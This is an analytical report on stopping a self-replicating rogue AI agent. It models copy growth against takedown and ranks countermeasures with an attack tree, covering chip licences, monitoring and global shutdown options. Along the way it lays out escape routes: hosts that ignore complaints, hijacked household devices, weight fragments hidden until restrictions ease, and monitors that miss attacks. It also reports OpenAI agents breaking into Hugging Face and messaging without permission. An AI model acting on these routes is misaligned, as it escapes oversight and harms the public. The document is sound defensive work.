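In a takedown, a host, network operator or court switches off machines or accounts that an agent uses. Unlike the other countermeasures, which are meant to prevent a copy from starting, takedown is used against copies that are already running. It can reach machines rented from providers that check identity (r), and hijacked servers (h) if their owners act. It seldom reaches machines rented from providers that don't check identity (u) or household devices (d).

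An agent that loses one copy can start another, so defenders have to remove copies faster than the agent makes them.

### Who can switch a machine off

| Who | What they can switch off | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Accounts and rented machines in its own data centres | Signs that the customer has broken its terms |
| Owner of a hijacked server | That server | To notice the copy |
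| Network operator | A customer's connection, or traffic to a harmful address | The address, and a contract or law that allows the block |
| Device maker | A flaw or program on the devices it sold | A working update system |
| Police, with a court's approval | Servers and domain names in their own country | Evidence that satisfies a judge |

A cloud provider can usually act fastest, because its contract lets it suspend a customer on suspicion. Police need stronger evidence, and the machine has to be in their own country or in one that will help them.

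In May 2026, a security researcher told the Dutch authorities about a network of about 17 million hijacked devices. Investigators pressured a local hosting company, which took the network's servers offline while police seized several of them, according to HotHardware's *17 Million Devices Just Got Rescued From A Massive Global Botnet*. TechRadar's *17 million strong botnet of compromised devices dismantled by Dutch authorities* puts the number of servers at 200. Press reports link the network to a Russian company, but the servers were in the Netherlands, so the police didn't need Russia's help.

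Acting in several countries takes more organising. In March 2026, US investigators seized domain names and virtual servers that controlled four networks of hijacked devices, while Canada and Germany ran their own operations. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists 20 companies and other organisations that helped, including Amazon, Google and PayPal. It would be hard to assemble such a group for every move if an agent changed machines every few days.

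The network operator is usually best placed to deal with household devices, because it knows which customer is behind an address. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) reports a test involving 220 customers of one medium-sized operator who had devices infected with the Mirai malware. The operator quarantined some customers, leaving them able to reach little besides instructions for cleaning their devices. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers' infections were gone. Customers who got only an e-mail did no better than those who got no warning.

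Quarantine works even though customers can often leave it early. Çetin, Altena and colleagues analysed 1,736 quarantines at a medium-sized operator in 2017. Customers could release themselves the first two times, and about two-thirds did, but 71% of these had removed the infection during their first quarantine. According to Engadget, Anthropic recommends the same approach against AI worms. However, Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes quarantine as expensive and difficult to scale.

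Device makers could fix millions of devices with one update, but many of the most vulnerable devices come from companies that are unlikely to issue one. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that cheap television boxes sell under many obscure brand names, and that a considerable share come with malware preinstalled. From December 2027, an EU law will require manufacturers to supply security fixes for a product's whole advertised life, according to Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV*.

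### How fast is fast enough?

The reference tree leaves out time, so a host that removes copies within an hour looks the same as one that takes a year.

Some variants of attack trees represent the order and timing of steps. One adds a "sequential AND" node, which the attacker reaches only by completing the steps below it in a fixed order. Others give each step a duration and convert the tree into timed automata, which are models with built-in clocks, so that a program can check whether a defender can act in time. Such a tree could show whether a provider can close an account before the agent finishes installing a model. But it models a single attack, while takedown has to deal with a growing population of copies.

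A simple growth model is more useful for this. Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate of b a day, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of d a day. The number of copies after t days is then

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

If copies double every 4 days when nobody removes them, the copying rate b satisfies e^(4b) = 2, so b = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 per day. The population shrinks only if the removal rate d is larger than b. A copy survives for 1/d days on average, so the average survival time has to be less than 1/b, or about 5.8 days.

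Each copy makes another every 5.8 days on average, so defenders have to remove it before it replaces itself. This limit is longer than the doubling time because new copies start copying too.

The doubling time of 4 days is an assumption that would suit television boxes, where setting up a copy can take days. In Air and colleagues' tests, however, copying to a prepared server took an hour or less. Mirai, which was ordinary malware, doubled every 76 minutes in its first hours, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. To shrink the botnet at that stage, defenders would have had to clean the average device within 110 minutes.

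### Hosts beyond reach

In the model so far, defenders can eventually remove every copy. Now suppose that one new copy in five lands on a host they can't reach, such as a provider that ignores complaints, and that they remove all other copies instantly.

Immediately removing every copy from 80% of hosts makes growth five times slower but does not stop it. Copies on the other 20% survive, and each still starts 0.173 new copies a day, four-fifths of which are removed at once. The surviving population therefore grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.173 = 0.035 per day and doubles every ln 2 / 0.035 = 20 days.

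For removal that takes some time, let R be the number of copies within reach, U the number beyond reach, and s the share of new copies that land beyond reach. Each day

- R changes by (1 − s)b(R + U) − dR
- U changes by sb(R + U).

After a while both groups grow at the same rate, g. Replacing the two changes with gR and gU and eliminating R and U gives

g² + (d − b)g − sbd = 0

The two solutions of this equation multiply to −sbd, which is negative, so one of them is always positive. The population therefore grows in the long run if any new copies end up where defenders can't reach them, however fast defenders remove the rest. The table gives the results for copies that would otherwise double every 4 days.

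| Average survival within reach | No copies beyond reach | One new copy in ten beyond reach | One new copy in five beyond reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Doubles every 5.0 days | Doubles every 4.8 days | Doubles every 4.7 days |
| 10 days | Doubles every 9.5 days | Doubles every 7.5 days | Doubles every 6.5 days |
| 1 day | Halves every 20 hours | Doubles every 34 days | Doubles every 17 days |
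| 1 hour | Halves every 42 minutes | Doubles every 40 days | Doubles every 20 days |

Being able to remove more of the copies matters more than removing them faster, but only once removal is already fast. If one new copy in five is beyond reach and the others survive for a day, cutting that to an hour lengthens the doubling time only from 17 days to 20. Halving the share beyond reach instead lengthens it to 34 days. But if the reachable copies survive for 30 days, halving that share barely changes the doubling time, and defenders should speed up removal first.

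Defenders also don't have to be fast everywhere. If they can eventually remove copies from the difficult hosts too, the population shrinks whenever the average survival time of new copies is below 5.8 days. For example, if the 80% of new copies on ordinary hosts last one day and the 20% on difficult hosts last 24 days, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 24 = 5.6 days, just below the threshold. A court order that takes three weeks can therefore make the difference between growth and decline, as long as the other hosts act within a day.

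These results assume, for simplicity, that copies are equally good at copying wherever they run, that a fixed proportion of new copies land on difficult hosts, and that the agent never runs out of money or machines.

Assuming a fixed proportion probably overstates how well takedown works. An agent that noticed where its copies survived would send more of them there. If it sent all of them, and those hosts were equally easy to use, the population would again double every 4 days. However, the assumption of unlimited machines overstates how far the agent could grow, because hosts that ignore complaints have a limited number of suitable processors. Growth there would stop once the agent filled them, although the copies would remain.

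### What happened to botnets

The closest real cases are botnets, networks of hijacked machines that an operator controls. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak in November 2016. By the end of February 2017 it had shrunk to about 100,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. It therefore halved roughly every 35 days during its decline, after doubling every 76 minutes at the start.

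Authorities and companies have since tried to disrupt several larger botnets.

| Date | Botnet | Action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | BadBox | Germany cut over 30,000 devices off from the operators | A second version infected over a million |
| December 2025 | Kimwolf, about 1.8 million devices | Unknown parties took down its control domains | New domains within one or two days |
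| March 2026 | Kimwolf and three others, over 3 million devices | Authorities seized control domains and servers | A sturdier version of Kimwolf already existed |
| May 2026 | Network seized in the Netherlands, about 17 million devices | A host took 200 servers offline | The devices were still infected |

The sizes are rough because investigators often count internet addresses, and one device can use several. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports 2.7 million addresses in three days but an estimated 1.8 million or so devices.

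Almost all of these operations took down the command servers but left the malware on the devices. The Dutch authorities stressed this, according to Telepolis.pl's *Ponad 17 mln zainfekowanych urządzeń. Padli łupem policji*, and network operators received lists of addresses so they could warn the owners. The malware also stayed on the devices in Germany, where SecurityWeek's *BadBox Botnet Powered by 1 Million Android Devices Disrupted* reports that the authorities intercepted the devices' communications.

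Taking down control domains can delay a botnet's operators by only a few days, as happened with Kimwolf. One of its control domains was taken down on 4 December 2025, and two days later XLab found a new version with six new domains. After another takedown on 10 December, a new version appeared the next day. On 12 December the operators began storing the address of their control server on the Ethereum blockchain, where no company can delete it.

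XLab saw the number of Kimwolf devices active each day fall from 1.83 million to about 200,000. Much of that drop probably came from devices switching to servers XLab couldn't observe. Benjamin Brundage, who runs the security company Synthient, told Krebs on Security that he had watched Kimwolf grow back from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

The police operation in March 2026 came too late to catch the operators unprepared. On 3 February, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found the next version of Kimwolf, which looks up its control server on Ethereum and falls back on a server hidden behind Tor. According to Clubic, the March seizures hit infrastructure the operators were already abandoning, and police arrested the alleged leader in Canada in May. DDoS attacks in Russia didn't ease after the seizures, according to CNews'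 *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026), which draws on data from the security company StormWall. Other botnets may have been responsible for them.

Removing one botnet can also help another grow. An engineer at the network company Lumen told CyberScoop that the seizure of the Rapper Bot botnet and the arrest of its alleged leader in August 2025 cleared the way for Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru, to reach full strength. In the growth model, a takedown that leaves devices vulnerable returns them to the supply of machines that other botnets can infect.

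Closing the route a botnet spreads through avoids this problem because it lowers b. Kimwolf grew largely through IPIDEA, a Chinese company that rents out access to other people's internet connections. A fault in its service let customers reach other devices in the homes whose connections they rented. Brundage reported the fault on 17 December, and by 25 December IPIDEA said it had blocked the route. He thought the fix worked, and it meant that one company's change cut off a route into millions of homes without anyone having to find the individual devices.

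A rogue agent would differ from a botnet in ways that help each side. If every copy has its own weights, there may be no control server to seize, and a copy that loses contact with the others can continue alone. The nearest precedent is Sality, a botnet whose machines passed instructions directly to each other. Kitson's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* (2026) reports that it ran for 23 years before US and eastern European authorities disrupted it on 31 August 2026. Investigators redirected the infected machines' traffic away from the criminals (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026). Redirecting traffic would not stop a copy of an agent that can plan its own next step.

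AI agents need much more computing power than ordinary malware, which helps defenders. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents might take over the entire internet with a "persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, replied that such agents need a model and processors. A company can cut off access to a model it hosts, and an attacker who runs an open model has to pay for computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee said (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

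Lee's argument is convincing for an agent that rents its machines or uses a hosted model. It is weaker for an agent that runs an open-weight model on hijacked servers, as the Toronto worm was designed to do, because the servers' owners pay for the computing. Cybernews reports that Anthropic researchers advise preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some companies sell "bulletproof" hosting, which means they ignore complaints about their customers. Mirai's first infections came from a single address at such a host. Unit 42 traced Kimwolf's new version to 22 linked servers, all in one network in Saint Petersburg. The operators added them over about six weeks from 18 December 2025, just after the takedowns that month.

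When a hosting company won't take down a server, a network operator can refuse to carry traffic to it. Lumen blocked more than 550 control servers of the Kimwolf and Aisuru botnets this way in four months, an average of four to five a day. Kimwolf's operators restored service within hours at first, but Lumen kept blocking new servers as they appeared, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*.

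Network blocking lets defenders isolate a server without the host's consent, but it works better against a botnet than against an AI copy. Blocking a botnet's control server leaves thousands of devices without orders, while blocking a server that runs one self-sufficient AI copy isolates only that copy, and only from the networks that take part.

Hosting companies outside Russia can also remain a source of attacks for months. In July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare called the German firm 3XK Tech the largest source of one type of attack traffic. That November, another security company traced about three-quarters of the scanning for a newly discovered flaw to 3XK's addresses, according to TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics*. Neither finding proves that the firm ignored complaints, since new customers may have replaced the ones it removed, but for defenders the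 result is much the same either way.

Sanctions are meant to cut such companies off from banks and suppliers. The evidence that they work is weak, at least for the related business of renting out hijacked home connections. One such service, 911S5, closed in 2022 after Krebs on Security investigated it, and the US Treasury sanctioned its alleged creators in 2024. By then, IPIDEA's sister service 922 Proxy was already advertising itself as a replacement. Brundage and another researcher think IPIDEA is the second or third reincarnation of 911S5.

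Sanctions might still help in the growth model if they shorten how long copies survive on difficult hosts. If ordinary hosts remove copies within a day, reducing survival on difficult hosts from a year to three weeks would shrink the population. The history of 911S5 suggests that a successor would soon offer the agent new machines, so defenders would have to keep finding and sanctioning successors.

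### How AI companies plan to stop their own agents

An AI company has the most control over agents that run in its own data centres, but it still has to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

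OpenAI says one of its teams had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. The leaders who handled the security incident in July didn't know about the messages.

OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

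A pause within an hour would be fast enough for any of the growth rates above, even Mirai's. But it covers only agents on machines that OpenAI controls, and only behaviour that the monitoring detects.

The second gap can be large. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports an Anthropic test with 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring had ten chances to catch each attack. It caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Those 20 are like hosts beyond reach, because running the same monitoring more often would not have caught them. Anthropic would have to change what the monitoring looks for.

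Axios also describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from the software company MuleSoft. It lets a business stop a single request, one agent or everything on its account, and blocks the logins that the agent needs. This should work well for agents that the business runs itself. It wouldn't stop a copy on somebody else's server unless that copy depended on the same logins.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a more ambitious proposal in 2024. Advanced chips would need a valid "operating license" and would stop working without one. If the licence expired regularly, takedown could work even at a provider that ignored every complaint, because the rogue copy's processors would stop running.

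The think tank says that existing versions of the technology would first need to be harder to defeat, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to ensure every chip had it. Processors already in use without it would keep running, as would the chips in household televisions.

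## Does any single countermeasure cut every route?

No single countermeasure cuts every route. Even if all four countermeasures worked perfectly on every leaf they cover, each one alone would leave at least six of the 18 minimal attacks open, and all four together would leave two open.

| Countermeasure | Leaves it blocks | Minimal attacks left | One route that stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | r | 12 | Rent from a provider that doesn't check |
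| Weight security | w1 | 12 | Download an open-weight model |
| Takedown | r, h | 9 | Rent from a provider that doesn't check |
| Payment monitoring | f, e | 6 | Break into a server |
| All four | w1, r, f, e, h | 2 | Take over household devices |

The table is based on assumptions that favor the defender, namely that nobody can pay a stranger to pass an identity check, that payment firms can stop earned money as well as stolen money, and that hosts remove a copy as soon as it starts.

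The two remaining attacks are {w2, d} and {w3, d}, in which the agent runs on hijacked household devices and uses an open-weight model or a hosted model, respectively. Neither puts an agent in a strong position today, because televisions run open-weight models very slowly and a company can close the account used to reach a hosted model. The four countermeasures together would therefore leave a much weaker agent, but it would still reach the root.

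The countermeasures also overlap. Payment monitoring blocks all renting and takedown covers r, so identity checks add nothing if either is perfect. Removing identity checks from the full set still leaves two attacks. Removing weight security instead leaves three, removing takedown leaves four, and removing payment monitoring leaves six.

None of the four countermeasures acts on d. If device makers and network operators secured every household device, then payment monitoring, takedown of hijacked servers and device security would together block f, e, h and d, which is one of the two machine-side cuts. In yes-or-no terms, the agent could then never get a machine, and identity checks and weight security would add nothing, but this requires all three controls to be perfect.

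### Chances instead of counts

If every leaf has a 0.3 chance of working, independently of the others, the agent gets a model with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. It finds a provider with probability 0.51 and gets money with probability 0.51, so renting works with probability 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. With the two hijacking leaves included, its chance of getting a machine is 1 − 0.74 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.637. It reaches the root with probability 0.657 × 0.637 = 0.42.

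The table repeats this calculation with each countermeasure in place, still perfect within its reach. The last two columns change the starting numbers.

| Countermeasure | Every leaf at 0.3 | Open-weight model certain (w2 = 1) | Unchecked provider certain too (w2 = u = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Identity checks | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Payment monitoring | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
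| Weight security | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Takedown | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Payment monitoring blocks the most attacks, but it ranks third in the first column, behind takedown and weight security. The 12 attacks it blocks are combinations of the same few steps, and each attack needs a provider as well as money. The whole renting branch works with probability 0.26, less than the 0.3 for breaking into a server. Takedown removes the server leaf and cuts the chance of renting to 0.15. Weight security ranks slightly above payment monitoring because there are only three ways to get a model, and the agent needs one whatever machine it uses.

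Nobody has measured these probabilities. The value of 0.3 is a placeholder, and it is clearly too low for two leaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so w2 should be close to 1. Weight security then does nothing to prevent a working copy, although it still limits how capable the copy can be. If the agent is also certain to find a provider that doesn't check customers, identity checks do nothing either, and payment monitoring becomes more effective than takedown.

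The ranking therefore depends on guesses. In every column, though, each countermeasure on its own leaves the agent a substantial chance. In the last two columns, all four together leave it a 0.30 chance, which is the assumed chance of taking over suitable devices.

### What a leaky layer is worth

With every leaf back at 0.3, the cut made up of payment monitoring, takedown of hijacked servers and device security reduces the agent's probability of reaching the root to zero if each control works perfectly. If each control stops only 80% of the attempts that would have worked, the chances for f, e, h and d fall from 0.3 to 0.06, and the agent reaches the root with probability 0.11.

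If the defender adds identity checks and weight security, also 80% effective, the probability falls to 0.08. These two controls added nothing when the cut was perfect, but now they remove about a quarter of the remaining risk. If open-weight models are certain to be available, the two controls lower the probability only from 0.17 to 0.15, and the whole reduction comes from identity checks.

Several mediocre controls can also be as effective as a single excellent one. If each of the original four works half the time, the agent's chance of success is 0.27, the same as with a perfect takedown and no other controls.

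### Looking for a control at the root

A control at the root of the tree would have to stop a copy wherever it runs and however it got its model. Axios, reporting on companies' attempts to build kill switches, wrote of strong AI systems that "There's no single plug to pull." Researchers have still examined several candidates for such a control.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, covers three options: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI. Vermeer considered only an AI that was spreading worldwide and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He also limited the options to measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone. The table adds two candidates from other work.

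| Candidate | Copies it could miss | Damage to everyone else | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Those on shielded machines or outside the areas hit | Loss of power and communications, possible nuclear war | Effect on real electronics unknown |
| Internet shutdown | Those that already have their own model and machine | Disruption of finance, public safety and industry | Needs control of many organisations, some of them foreign |
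| AI that hunts the agent | Those on machines it can't enter | It could itself escape control | No working version |
| Cutting the electricity | Those with their own power supply, or stored for later | Disruption of medical care, food and water for billions | Easy for one building, very hard worldwide |
| Licences for AI chips | Those on older chips and household devices | Legitimate AI work stops if the licences lapse for everyone | Years away |

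**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground creates a pulse that induces damaging voltages in wires and circuits. The pulse would affect rented and hijacked machines alike. But each blast produces more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. At the same rate, covering all of the land would take about 1,500.

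Even then, the pulse might not destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so large data centres, which have the hardware an agent most needs, may be among the better-protected targets. The pulse would also destroy equipment people needed to fight the AI, and it would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. Where defenders know which machines to target, cutting the power to a data centre or a region would do less damage.

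Vermeer considers shutting down the internet by disrupting the systems that route traffic, the directory that translates names into numerical addresses, or the physical connections between networks. The directory may be the easiest target for the United States, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But stored copies of directory entries would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

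A complete internet shutdown would stop an agent from renting machines online, breaking into distant servers or using a hosted model, but it wouldn't stop a copy that already had its own weights and a server. In Vermeer's words, it would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. In the growth model used earlier for takedown, the copying rate would fall towards zero, but the removal rate might fall too, because hosting companies and police coordinate over the internet.

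Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that could be used against the agent. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the agent needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the agent and delete them. In principle, either could reach both household devices and servers, which none of the four ordinary countermeasures does. The hunter could also run on whole data centres, while the agent would have to use whatever machines it could find.

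Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. To beat an unconstrained agent, the hunting agent might need so much independence that people couldn't control it. The defenders would then have created a second rogue agent, which is the outcome at the root of the tree.

Every copy needs electricity, a requirement the reference tree leaves out, so cutting off all power would block every route. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves such shutdowns for when humanity is about to lose control of its future, because they would probably harm billions of people. On a smaller scale, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that unplugging one data centre also stops any important non-AI computing there.

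The power also has to come back on. In Gruetzemacher's hypothetical example, an agent hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, together with a program that follows the news and reassembles the agent when restrictions seem to be easing. Defenders would have to remove the stored pieces before lifting the restrictions, or replace the equipment.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that runs only in data centres. If the AI has spread widely across personal computers, they say it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible at all.

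### Who would give the order?

In a separate RAND study, *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how officials might respond to such a crisis. They ran the same exercise with four groups totaling 50 people, 17 of them current or former US government principals or staff. The players, acting as the president's senior security advisers, first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the game, they learned that AI agents had caused it and were spreading worldwide.

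During that week the players didn't know whether China or a rogue agent was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to move against it quickly, but if it was a rogue agent, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. A population of copies that doubled every four days would more than triple in a week.

All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk and leave the rest running. They didn't know which machines those were, or whether the government could coordinate such a shutdown. Their ideas for attacking the agent ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one group pointed out that the agent would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response.

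The scenario by Smith and colleagues begins after the agents have spread, so the exercise can't show how likely that spread is. It is better evidence about preparation, because people with relevant experience looked for a plan and found none.

A Democratic and a Republican representative introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congressman Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). That authority would help with models and machines that American companies control, but it wouldn't let anyone switch off a copy at an uncooperative foreign host.

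### Licences for every AI chip

Chip licences would let an authority stop a processor without the host's help, and could be far more selective than an electromagnetic pulse or a power cut. The licences would have to expire, because a chip's owner could block a stop signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

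Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how this could work. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some essential part of the chip:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
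4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops its part of the chip.

To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them. This is close to an AND node with thousands of children. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the blocks would probably have to be larger, because the estimate leaves out protection against some known physical attacks. A rogue agent would need a person to carry out those attacks. Stealing the authority's signing keys might be easier, and would let the agent issue itself unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. But if somebody destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips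 would stop permanently. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA objects to kill switches in general because they create "single points of failure".

The system would block r, u and h if it were secure, every data-centre chip had it, and the authority refused a licence to every chip running a rogue copy. Only the three attacks that use household devices would remain. With every leaf at 0.3, the agent's chance of success would be 0.20, lower than with any one of the four countermeasures.

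But the authority would first have to know which chips to refuse. A hijacked server usually belongs to an honest company with a valid licence, and the basic off-switch doesn't check whose program is running, so in practice using it would be a form of takedown. The authority could stop every AI chip without finding the agent, but this would also stop everyone else's AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the need to hand over critical tasks as one reason shutdowns are difficult. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or workloads. An honest company's chips could then block the agent's model even if nobody had discovered the break-in.

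Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based monitoring and restriction their lowest rating for readiness, meaning it has no working prototype. They give the same rating to monitoring or restricting consumer computers. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. He also expects countries that import chips to resist giving a foreign authority the power to switch them off.

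Older chips would stay in use for some of that time. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the off-switch, older chips would provide about 4% of the total after four years. That might be too little to train a leading model, but an agent needs only a few chips to run.

Congress is close to passing a more modest measure. The Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced AI chips, to stop smuggling to China and elsewhere, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December 2026 it got the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it isn't law yet. One way to check is to time a signal to the chip, which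 locates it to within about 50 miles. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says this needs only a software update and wouldn't create a kill switch. The checks could help authorities find a smuggled chip, but they wouldn't reveal what it was running or stop it.

### How far can these results be trusted?

The conclusions above depend on the simplifying assumptions that the tree is complete, that its steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent tries each step once.

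The tree could include a tenth leaf for a person who knowingly hosts a copy of the AI. Barnett and colleagues take this possibility seriously enough to suggest publicity campaigns against cooperating with rogue AIs. With that leaf added, the tree has 21 minimal attacks. Weight security leaves 14 of them open, identity checks 15, takedown 12, and payment monitoring 9. All four countermeasures together leave 4 open.

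So it is still true that none of the four countermeasures is enough on its own. But blocking f, e, h and d together no longer stops every attack, because three now remain. The ranking is also fragile. Takedown was clearly ahead before, but with the new leaf also set to 0.3, takedown and weight security each leave the agent a 0.38 chance of success.

If the tree omits a step that every route needs, such as getting electricity, a defender could cut every route by blocking that step. The tree can therefore show that these four countermeasures don't cut every route, but it can't rule out another that would.

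Suppose two controls guard the same route and each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail in 4% of cases. If they always fail together, both fail in 20% of cases, and the second control adds no protection.

Shared failures make layers on the same route less valuable, but they can make a cut across different routes more reliable. When the controls are on different routes, the agent needs only one gap. It finds one in 36% of cases if the controls fail independently and in 20% if they fail together.

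In the leaky example, suppose all the controls fail in the same fifth of cases and otherwise work perfectly. The agent's chance is then 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.08, and identity checks and weight security, which had removed a quarter of the remaining risk, no longer reduce it. This could happen if, for example, several companies used the same AI model to detect intruders and the agent knew how to avoid it.

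An agent that gets only one attempt, and adapts to the countermeasures, will choose the best route still open. If every leaf succeeds with probability 0.3, a hijacking attack takes two steps and works with probability 0.09, while renting takes three and works with probability 0.027. Some hijacking attack remains open even with all four countermeasures in place, so the agent's best chance stays at 0.09 and, by this measure, the countermeasures achieve nothing.

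An agent that can keep trying is even harder to stop. Ten independent attempts at a leaf raise the chance of success there from 0.3 to 0.97. The agent then reaches the root with probability 0.97 even if all four countermeasures work perfectly on everything they cover. Against the leaky cut, it reaches the root with probability 0.92, compared with 0.11 when it tried each step once. Only a cut that never leaks still stops it, and an agent that keeps looking is also more likely to find a leaf that the tree omits.

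However, failed attempts can expose the agent. Suppose an agent has only one copy and is trying to break into servers, and each failure carries a 10% chance that somebody finds the copy and switches it off. If each attempt works with probability 0.3, the agent eventually succeeds with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81. If an imperfect control lowers the chance of success per attempt to 0.06, that probability falls to 0.39. With no risk of exposure and unlimited time, the agent would eventually succeed in both cases.
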